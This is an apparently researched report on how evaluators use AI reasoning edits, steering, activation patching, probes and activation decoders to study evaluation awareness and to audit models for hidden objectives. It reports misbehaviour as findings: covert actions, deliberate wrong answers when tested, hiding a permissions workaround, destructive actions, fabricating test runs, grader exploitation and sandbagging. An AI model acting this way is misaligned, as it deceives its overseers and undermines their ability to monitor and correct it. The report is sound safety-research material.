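An experimenter who suspects that a particular thought caused a behaviour can edit that thought. They save the model's reasoning from a run, delete or rewrite the passages that mention a test, let the model continue from the edited text, and count how often the behaviour follows. For the opposite experiment, they insert a passage about being tested into reasoning that lacks one. Both experiments require the raw reasoning rather than a summary, and an interface that lets the model continue from words it didn't write.

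Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a counterfactual test on o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and measured how often it took covert actions, which a model conceals from the people overseeing it. Removing reasoning about evaluation raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates presumably differ because the reasoning can be removed only from runs that contain it and inserted only into runs that lack it.

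The two edits together are much more convincing than either one alone because they had opposite effects. If tampering with a model's reasoning simply confused it and made it behave worse, insertion should have raised the rate as removal did, but insertion lowered it. With 300 runs per condition, the 11-point rise after removal would have an interval of about 6 points each way, which excludes zero. The 5.9-point fall after insertion is less certain, because its interval would include zero at that sample size and would need about 370 runs per condition to exclude it.

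Insertion also had only about half the effect of removal. Perhaps a sentence someone else added to the reasoning influences the model less than one it wrote itself, but we can't tell from the figures.

Both edits leave the clues in the prompt, and the model may still respond to those clues without mentioning them, as the models trained by Montoya and colleagues did. The 11 points therefore measure the effect of the written thought, and the effect of recognition could be larger. It could also be smaller in other models, since work on open models found little effect from similar edits.

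Replacing all of a model's reasoning can change its answers without showing which part of the reasoning mattered. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts that led models to reason about being evaluated and then give wrong answers on purpose. When the experimenters replaced this reasoning with clean reasoning, the models answered correctly in 2,402 of 2,419 cases, which the paper presents as proof that the original reasoning caused the failures. The result shows that the answers depend on the written reasoning. But clean reasoning about a problem is likely to contain the steps that solve it, so the replacement may have supplied the solution as well as removing the thought about a test. Deleting only the sentences about the test and keeping the rest of the reasoning would separate these two effects.

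Handwritten edits may also produce text the model would never have written. Montoya and colleagues avoided this by letting the model regenerate its own reasoning until the mentions disappeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a related method. To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked, the researchers cut off real transcripts just before the action and sampled new continuations from that point. Everything up to the decision was identical in every run, so they could change the model's activations and compare how often it still took the destructive action.

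### Changing the activations

In steering, the experimenter scales a direction, usually a difference of means, and adds it to the model's activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, m\, \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $m$ is the average length of the model's activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the added vector is a tenth as long as the average activation. A negative $\alpha$ steers the model in the opposite direction. The experimenter also chooses which layers and tokens to steer.

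There are two ways to suppress a signal. Subtracting a fixed amount, as Anthropic does, is the simpler one, but it subtracts just as much when the signal was weak or absent, so it can push the model past neutral towards the opposite. The other is to remove whatever amount of the direction is present:

$$h' = h - (\hat{v}^\top h)\,\hat{v}$$

This leaves the activation with no component along $\hat{v}$. That isn't necessarily neutral either, because the typical component in ordinary activations may be well above or below zero.

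Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another instead of adding an artificial direction. The experimenter needs two prompts that differ in the suspected cause and otherwise line up token by token. They run the model on prompt B, save the activation at one layer and token, and then run it on prompt A with the saved activation in place of the original. If patching moves the behaviour from its rate on A towards its rate on B, that location carries some of the difference between the prompts. The share is

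$$\frac{r_{\text{patched}} - r_A}{r_B - r_A}$$

A model might admit its mistakes in 90% of runs when the prompt mentions an evaluator and in 60% when it mentions a customer. If copying one activation from the customer run into the evaluator run lowers the rate from 90% to 70%, the copy reproduces 20 of the 30 percentage points, or two thirds of the prompt's effect. This connects an internal state to the effect of a prompt, which neither a prompt edit nor a probe can do alone. However, the copied activation contains everything the model has stored there about the customer prompt, such as a friendlier tone, and not only whether the model is in a test.

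To use patching, an evaluator needs the same access as for steering, or a developer who will run the intervention or offer an interface for it. Saved activations are not enough for either method.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 to find out whether the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. The researchers built four steering vectors from contrasting prompts. Two came from a published set of system prompts that describe either an evaluation or ordinary use, and differed slightly in how the activations were recorded. The third contrasted a sentence saying that the assistant was "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one saying that it was having a conversation. The fourth contrasted fictional scenarios with real ones.

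The researchers made control vectors in the same way from sentences unrelated to testing or safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station." If suppressing the difference between arriving and leaving changed the model's behaviour as much as suppressing the difference between a test and a conversation, the content of the test-versus-conversation vector could hardly explain the change.

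The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was about as strong as they could go before the outputs began to degenerate. They then ran their automated audits, in which another model plays out many scenarios with Claude and a grader scores Claude's conduct.

Only the vector that contrasted testing with conversation had a clear effect; the other three vectors and the controls had much smaller ones. Under that vector, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more. Its rate of misaligned behaviour rose above the ordinary rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from the model going along with users who wanted to misuse it and with harmful instructions in the system prompt. In separate simulations of blackmail,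 research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector.

The experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview used the same steering strength and kind of control, but three new vectors. The first came from prompts in which an agent does or does not recognise a test, the second from prompts about whether anyone is monitoring the outputs, and the third from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed. Suppressing any of the three moderately increased misbehaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but none exceeded 4 out of 10, and the steered model still misbehaved less than an unsteered Opus 4.6.

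The second experiment provides better evidence than the first. In the first, one vector in four worked, and trying more vectors makes it more likely that one will stand out by luck. In the second, three vectors built from different prompts all moved behaviour in the same direction. This agreement is strong evidence because the wording of contrast prompts can greatly change the resulting vector. To the extent that the steering worked, neither result suggests that the models were concealing drastically different behaviour.

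### Edits that change more than one thing

Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the rise in Opus 4.6. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or checking whether it is being tested might be part of how it detects suspicious requests, so suppressing that check would also make it worse at detecting misuse. The second explanation wouldn't imply that the unsteered model behaves worse with real users.

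One way to tell them apart would be to apply the same steering to harmful requests that the model doesn't take for tests. If the model also complied with those requests more often, the steering must be affecting something other than the model's recognition of tests.

"Evaluation awareness" may cover several things. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguished two kinds of remarks in the reasoning of the open model Qwen3-32B, those saying that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions and those saying that the user was testing its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind than after the second. Suppressing both at once could therefore raise compliance, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which kind was more common. An experimenter would have to suppress them separately to learn the effect of each.

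For prompt edits, the best control is a set of similar edits that differ only in the suspected cause. Karvonen and colleagues tried several names for the parameters of randomNum. "Upper" and "lower" triggered the same mistake as "max" and "min", while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, as "a" and "b" did. The mistake appeared only with names that suggest a range, so renaming alone can't explain why it disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues say in their summary that such clean counterfactuals are often difficult to design, and they used a language model to filter out edits that changed several variables at once.

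When the test uses steering, control vectors provide the comparison, but they can also change behaviour themselves. In *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith reports that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's method on the open model GLM-5, using a blackmail scenario. One control vector, built from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector built from evaluation and deployment prompts. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to no blackmail and many statements that the scenario was an evaluation. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments are probably detecting real sensitivity to tests, but wants more work on these side effects before anyone relies on the vectors.

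Random interventions don't always have such large effects. *Angular Steering* (2025) changes whether models refuse requests by rotating their activations within a plane, but rotating them within a randomly chosen plane had little effect on five of six models. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model, the method and the behaviour, so each experiment needs its own controls.

A handful of controls is too few. Even if the vector for evaluation awareness were no different from the controls, it would have a one in five chance of producing the largest effect when tested against four of them. With 19 controls of the same length, the chance falls to one in twenty. Evaluators should compare the vector's effect with the whole spread of control effects rather than with their average, which could be close to zero even if individual controls have large effects in opposite directions.

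Lee and colleagues find similar faults in much research that intervenes on model internals. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, has different effects on similar inputs, or has the same effect as changing a quite different feature. They argue that anyone making a causal claim should predict the result of an intervention and state in advance what would count as failure. An auditor could write down beforehand which behaviour should change, in which direction, and which others should stay the same.

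### Steering too hard

A strong enough intervention will change almost anything a model does. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B, some combinations of layer and steering strength produced empty responses, which they left out of their averages. A smaller loss of ability would be harder to notice and could easily be mistaken for a change in character. For example, a model that has become worse at understanding requests might help with a harmful one because it didn't recognise the harm.

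The usual safeguard is to run ordinary capability tests under the same steering. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 this way on two sets of questions about laboratory biology and found no significant change in accuracy. The researchers also used this test to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming on these questions, and found no sign of it. Donnelly and colleagues chose their steering strength partly by accuracy, settling on pushes of 10% to 12% of the activation's length at each of six layers.

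A steered model can pass such tests and still be in a state that no real prompt produces. In the invented model with two numbers per activation, real requests scored from 1 to 6 on the test direction and test prompts from 10 to 17. Steering a test prompt down to a score of 4 might make it resemble a real request, but steering it down to −30 would make it resemble neither kind of prompt. Experimenters can reduce this risk by first recording scores on ordinary prompts, then keeping the steered scores within that range. Patching also helps because it copies activations that the model actually computed, although a copied activation may not fit with the others around it.

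Testing several steering strengths in both directions also helps. Anthropic's researchers steered an early version of Mythos Preview that had searched a computer's memory for login credentials after it found that it lacked the ones it needed. They used a sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code. Weakening the feature reduced the search, as expected, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search, but because the model now declared the task unsafe and refused. The researchers could distinguish these effects because they counted refusals separately from ordinary completions. Someone who tested only strengthening might have concluded that the feature prevents risky behaviour. In other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification suppressed it.

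*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that steering models' awareness of being tested significantly affected their safety behaviour, but that the effect differed between models. A steering strength and direction that work on one model therefore need rechecking on another.

### When nothing changes

If an edit makes no difference, the suspected cause may be irrelevant, or the edit may have failed to change it. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that the effects of steering varied widely and that in many cases a vector may not correspond to the concept its designers intended.

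Blackmail by Opus 4.6 stayed near zero under steering, but this may not show that the model would avoid blackmail in real life. Anthropic checked whether the steering had worked by using an activation oracle to read 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript. Written mentions of a test had almost vanished, but the oracle still found signs of test awareness in a fairly high share of transcripts. If the oracle is right, the steered model often still recognised the test, as the unsteered model had, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model acts when it believes the scenario is real.

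This check needs a reading method that is independent of the vector, and no current method is very reliable. Another option is to test the steering on a behaviour known to depend on the suspected cause. The marker that Donnelly and colleagues trained into their model is one such behaviour. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the marker.

| Prompts | No change | Prompt states that this is not an evaluation | Steering towards deployment |
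|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BBH | 63.2 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

On MMLU, one sentence in the prompt removed almost every marker, while steering removed fewer than one in ten. An auditor who used only steering would have badly underestimated how much the marker depended on the model recognising a test. On EvalAwareBench, where the marker was already rare, steering worked as well as the prompt. Steering seems to be least effective where the cues are strongest, which is also where an auditor most needs it.

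A null result can also occur when a behaviour has two causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose an implausible company name and the tidy arrangement of the incriminating emails are each enough for a model to recognise a scenario as a test. Correcting only one leaves the other in place, so neither edit shows an effect, and the auditor may rule out both causes. Correcting both together would reveal the effect.

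Some null results only reflect a lack of data. To claim that an edit has no important effect, an auditor should first decide how large an effect would matter, then collect enough runs for the confidence interval to exclude effects that large. Thirty runs per condition with rates near one half can't rule out an effect of 20 points in either direction, even if the two observed rates are identical.

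## How have developers used internal signals to evaluate their own models?

Developers hold the weights of their own models, so they can read or steer any activation. They publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Several of Anthropic's 2026 cards include a section of white-box analyses alongside the usual behavioural tests. These analyses have been most useful for suggesting what to investigate and for explaining odd behaviour. Anthropic has also begun to publish rates based on them, which are harder to interpret. The analyses have had little visible influence on Anthropic's risk ratings.

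### Monitoring a model during training

Anthropic monitored the activations of Claude Mythos Preview during training, before releasing the model to a small group of partners in April 2026. *Section 4b*, part of a third-party summary of the system card, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts at intervals during the later stages of training and flagged some of them. The pipeline used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading). *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, adds that the autoencoder read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and that its features included "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

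Training produces far more transcripts than anyone can read, so a filter that takes little compute is useful, and this one doesn't depend on explicit statements in the model's output. But it can detect only the concepts on its list, and an active feature is just a reason to read the transcript. The autoencoder was also trained on a single snapshot of the model. An autoencoder fitted to one checkpoint works less well on others, so some of the change in a feature during training could come from a change in how well the autoencoder fits the model.

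Anthropic also used internal signals to examine particular incidents. Its white-box section on Mythos Preview covers one case in which the model hid a workaround for its permissions and another in which it hid its access to the correct answer. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. This is useful because a model that deletes files by mistake needs a different remedy from one that represents the deletion as forbidden and goes ahead anyway, even though the two transcripts might look identical.

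Some of the findings would have been hard to guess from transcripts. According to *Overview*, another part of the same summary, positive emotions made Mythos Preview act more impulsively, while negative emotions made it more cautious. An evaluator could now look for this pattern in behaviour, for instance by comparing how often the model deletes something after a cheerful message and after a worried one.

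### Awareness of being graded

During much of its training, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to high scores. The model may come to represent the grader and what it rewards, which Anthropic calls grader awareness. Grader awareness overlaps with evaluation awareness, but it occurs while training is still shaping the model's behavior, so its effects could last long after training ends.

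Anthropic measured grader awareness in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were released in June 2026 and are the same model with different safeguards. Grader awareness varied between groups of coding environments, increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised the system card, reports that about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of grader exploitation showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative. The model almost never put this awareness into words.

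The 24% comes from the environments where one would most expect the problem, so it is not a rate for training as a whole. Coding exercises with automatic tests also look different from real users' requests, so part of the drop in deployment could reflect sensitivity to format, as with Devbunova's probe.

Anthropic also steered the model against grader awareness and found that it communicated differently in coding environments. According to Digital Applied, grader awareness led to more hedging and more conspicuous displays of transparency, but didn't affect the code itself. This result is much more informative than the 24% alone. If grader awareness mostly changes how the model describes its work, reviewers with limited time have reason to scrutinize its summaries more than its code.

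### An investigator that reads activations

Anthropic first used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In the pre-release audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to diagnose problems and to find evaluation awareness that the model did not state, then checked the cases they found with other interpretability methods and by changing the prompts. Anthropic had automated much of the search by the time of Opus 5, in July 2026. It used the same approach for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, which are again one model with two sets of safeguards.

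The process starts with transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring has flagged as concerning. A Claude-based investigator reads each one and uses an NLA to look for places where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote, or contains something its behaviour doesn't show. Claude then groups the findings into patterns, and people review the groups. Each pattern is rated on a five-point scale for how much the decoded state reveals about the model's motives, regardless of what the model did.

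Anthropic lists ten patterns for Mythos 5.1. The table shows six of them.

| Pattern | What the model did | What the NLA descriptions indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed caveat | Left a caveat out of its answer | The caveat mattered |
| Knowingly failed test | Took an unauthorised action | The environment was fake and the opportunity deliberate |
| Unstated evaluation awareness | Behaved well and never mentioned a test | The situation was a test |
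| Reasoning after the decision | Weighed up a harmful action at length | It had already decided to act |
| Imagined approval | Took a consequential action nobody had requested | The user had approved it |
| Fabrication | Made something up | The statement was invented |

In one case of fabrication, a user asked the model to rewrite the computer opponent in a browser game. The model produced two strategies and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code in the session. The NLA's descriptions for the tokens in that claim included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

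A careful reader could have caught the false claim without the NLA, because the transcript shows that the model had no tool for running code. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 had already described a similar case, in which the model claimed to have tested its work end to end when it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions make it more likely that the model fabricated the claim deliberately and wasn't simply confused about what it had done, but they don't prove it. The verbalizer, the half of the NLA that writes the descriptions, began as a copy of the model under study. It might have inferred that a session without tools can't contain a simulation, and described the report as invented for that reason.

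The evaluator could test whether confusion explains the false reports by cutting the transcript off just before the testing notes and sampling a few hundred continuations, half of them with an added reminder that the model cannot run code. Confusion would become a better explanation if the false reports disappeared with the reminder, and a worse one if they continued at the same rate.

The NLA contributed more in another case. Over many simulated months, the model talked with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It declined to make major decisions for them and kept directing them towards a therapist and the people in their life. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a grader, but at several tokens the NLA described the exchange in terms such as a "reward-model scoring example". The model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency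 test, but only much later. A reader of the transcript would have seen little except good conduct. The NLA can't show whether the model would have treated a real user differently, which remains unknown.

These findings may not hold for the released model, because all the activations came from an early snapshot and training continued afterwards. They also can't show how common the patterns were in ordinary use, because the investigator received transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. The pipeline would miss a model whose hidden motives never led to behaviour the monitoring flagged, which is the case where reading activations would be most valuable.

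The process also relies on Claude at nearly every step, and Claude might be lenient towards another Claude. In a separate test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of bad behaviour. It scored them 0.1 points out of 10 more favourably when told that Claude had written them, a bias so small that it would hardly matter. Shared blind spots are a bigger concern, because the investigator and the NLA could overlook the same thing, and the human reviewers might then never see it.

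### A check that used only transcripts

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, for example to appear safer on a test of dangerous capabilities. Internal signals seem an obvious way to detect it, because a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake, but for Mythos 5.1 Anthropic used what it calls a lightweight black-box audit. The audit covered 500 random transcripts from automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, run on a version of the model trained without the usual refusals, and 300 from automated cybersecurity tests. A grader model gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. The only transcript that scored above 2 for general strangeness contained a malformed tool call followed by gibberish.

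When none of $n$ independent samples contains something, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly $3/n$. For recognisable sandbagging in this audit, that limit is about 0.6% of transcripts in the first set and 1% in the second. The audit is much weaker evidence against sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes transcript checks less reassuring.

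The omission is a little surprising because Anthropic had already used steering to look for sandbagging in Opus 4.6. Repeating that experiment on a sample of the newer model's tests would have tested for sandbagging that can't be seen in a transcript.

### Turning readings into a rate

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card gives a combined score for unstated and stated awareness, rather than only a list of patterns. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated behavioural audit and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readings show no sign of the state in question. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is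 weak, or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more requires readings that connect the state to a specific choice or action.

For evaluation awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In Mythos Preview's card, *Overview* reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of audit transcripts. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because considering the possibility is a weaker criterion than letting it shape a choice.

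Sampling error is the easiest problem to deal with. If Anthropic had scored 200 transcripts per model, the rise of 8 percentage points from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 would have a 95% interval of nearly 10 points each way. With 500 per model, the interval would be about 6 points each way, and the rise would be distinguishable from zero.

Errors in the readings are harder to handle. Suppose the pipeline catches a share $s$ of the transcripts that truly qualify and wrongly counts a share $f$ of those that don't. If the true rate is $p$, the measured rate is

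$$m = sp + f(1-p)$$

and so

$$p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}$$

A pipeline can make two kinds of error: missing transcripts that involve evaluation awareness and wrongly counting ones that don't. If it correctly counts 70% of the transcripts that do ($s$ = 0.7) and measures a rate of 43%, the true rate would be 58% with 5% of the other transcripts wrongly counted, but 23% with 35% wrongly counted. Nobody knows either error rate for evaluation awareness.

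Errors cancel out in a comparison of two models only if the error rates are the same for both, and those rates can differ because some interpretability tools have to be retrained for each model. Suppose half the transcripts from each model truly qualified and the pipeline caught 70% of those. If it wrongly flagged none of the other transcripts from the older model but 16% of those from the newer one, the measured rate would rise from 35% to 43% even though the true rate was the same. The rise is still some evidence that Mythos 5.2 recognises tests more often, particularly since outside tests also suggest this, but the exact figures are not very reliable.

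The requirement that the readings connect awareness to a choice is also less causal than it sounds. NLA descriptions very rarely describe one thing as leading to another, so a judge who sees a test mentioned in the readings and a decision in the transcript may have to infer the connection.

### Measuring the effect on behaviour

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is a serious gap. In the September findings, awareness of a test accompanied good conduct in some transcripts and unauthorised actions in others. If both kinds count towards the 43%, nobody can use the figure to correct a behavioural score, because it doesn't indicate whether the score is too high or too low.

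*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside experiment that put models in a honeypot, a scenario designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when a line added to the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment required only black-box access and a couple of days.

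The result covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, but it also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable flaw. It may have cheated less on the honeypots because it is better at recognising traps, not because it is more honest, although one task can't establish this.

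OpenAI has also studied this problem through behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use, on long tasks where the model at some point met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations, which complicates the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for.

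Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one shifted the rate substantially the other way. The first finding seems to conflict with peralice's result, but the line peralice added also hinted at an objective by stating that the benchmark measured the agent's behaviour. The models and tasks differ too, so the hint may not be the whole explanation.

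A score for whether a model recognises a test doesn't capture what the model thinks is being tested, which may be what matters. Judging internal readings by Anthropic's 43% figure could therefore understate their usefulness. Some of the NLA findings on Mythos 5.1 concerned what the model thought was being tested, such as whether it would refuse a request. An evaluator could collect these descriptions, sort them by supposed objective, then edit prompts to see which ones change behaviour.

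### Influence on release decisions

Anthropic uses internal signals in its formal case that its models are safe enough to release. In its *Risk Report* (2026), it argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. It supports this claim with four arguments, which concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the training of the particular models, and the alignment assessment. The alignment assessment includes white-box analyses, behavioural audits, monitoring of real use and other tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

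Anthropic concluded that none of the ten patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern in Mythos 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the pipeline was to expose a serious problem if one existed. If a reviewer initially put the probability of such a problem at 2%, and thought the pipeline had a 50% chance of finding it, their estimate should fall to about 1%. With only a 10% chance of finding it, the estimate should fall to about 1.8%.

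Anthropic seems to have based its release decision and risk ratings on evidence other than internal signals. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as very low, then raised the rating to low for Mythos 5.1. It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which were discovered through the models' behavior. Anthropic kept the rating at low for Mythos 5.2 even though the score for evaluation awareness had risen.

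A rating can reasonably stay the same when one worrying number rises, but readers cannot judge whether it should have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel, and asks what result on its biology tests would have crossed the next threshold. The same question applies to the evaluation awareness score. If Anthropic had stated beforehand that a share above, for example, 40% would require a new suppression experiment before release, the 43% result would have required one.

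## Do internal signals tell an auditor more than outputs do?

Anthropic's audits of its own models can't show whether reading activations helped, because nobody knows what those audits missed or what a careful reader would have found in the transcripts alone. To measure the benefit, researchers need a model whose secret they already know and auditors who differ only in their tools. The tool's uplift is the difference in success rate between auditors who have it and auditors who don't.

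On the evidence so far, auditors usually learn more from outputs than from internal signals. Internal signals have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model, but good prompting has usually helped more. In a large 2026 test on behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained in, internal signals added nothing to what auditors could learn from the transcript.

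### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. This was the grader-exploiting model that added chocolate to recipes. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send prompts through an API, and it failed.

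The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, which is not an internal signal, so their success may not be due to the weights. A team could have searched the data for suspicious documents without looking at an activation. The sample was also only four teams. If one team was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team limited to the API.

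Human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, but software can. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes an investigator agent, built on a language model, that played the same game many times. The agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and read its internals. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick with its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

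Anthropic found that the internal readings and the data search were both key to winning. In one run, the agent suspected from the readings that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. The researchers developed and tested their agents on the same game, which may have inflated the win rates.

A later version of the game comes closer to separating the two resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents an NLA and found that they discovered the root of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could do so without the training data, which the researchers had also kept out of the NLA's training. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the success rate at 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the baselines. This is good evidence that an internal signal can sometimes substitute for training data.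 But an auditor that fails about six times in seven is not much use alone, and the evidence all comes from one model with one objective.

Access to the weights doesn't guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two that underperformed on purpose and three that only had odd habits. Using outputs and linear probes, the team classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that weren't underperforming on purpose. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, still slightly worse than random guessing would do on average. The probes responded to one of the models that underperformed on purpose, but also to harmless habits such as double negatives.

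### AuditBench

To compare tools properly, researchers need many hidden behaviours and many attempts to find each one. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours between them. For example, one quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only praise to users who work at Anthropic.

Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from chat transcripts that demonstrated it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. After this training the models often confessed when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers also trained them to conceal the behaviour. One version of the concealment training taught the models to imitate evasive replies. A tougher version, called KTO, also penalised confessions.

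The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the model being audited and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct. There were 13 sets of tools, including chat alone, and 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set, for a total of about 11,600 audits.

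With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used no internal signals, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second language model write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One of them had the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. With this tool, the model that praises Anthropic researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages helped the agent find the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour.

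The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour and how it had learned to hide that behaviour.

| Learned the behaviour from | Learned to hide it by | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
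| Transcripts | Imitation | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

The gains and losses roughly cancel out across the four classes, but individual tools differed widely within the averages. In the top row, the agent scored 11 points lower when it steered the model towards honesty than when it used chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. The activation oracle was one of the two strongest white-box tools.

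A single behaviour can also account for most of a gain. One model in the top row is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with the activation oracle. Each class contains 14 behaviours, so this adds almost 6 points to the oracle's average. The agent also found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with each of two black-box tools.

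The black-box tools' lead is also partly an artefact of how the models were trained. The raw-text tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had learned concealment by imitation, and in 82.6% of runs on document-trained models that had learned it through KTO. A model trained on 40,000 documents describing its own bad behaviour readily generates similar text, but a behaviour with another origin might leave no such text to generate. On the hardest models, which were trained on transcripts and then with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. If real hidden behaviours resemble the ones in these models, AuditBench offers little reason to favour either kind of tool.

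### Why good tools failed to help the agent

Some tools didn't help the agent, even though they produced accurate clues when the researchers examined the tools' output directly. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer several explanations for it.

The agent never tried the tool in two thirds of the runs where it had to write its own openings for the target to continue. When it could force the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. Having a second model do this work raised the result from 35% to more than 50%.

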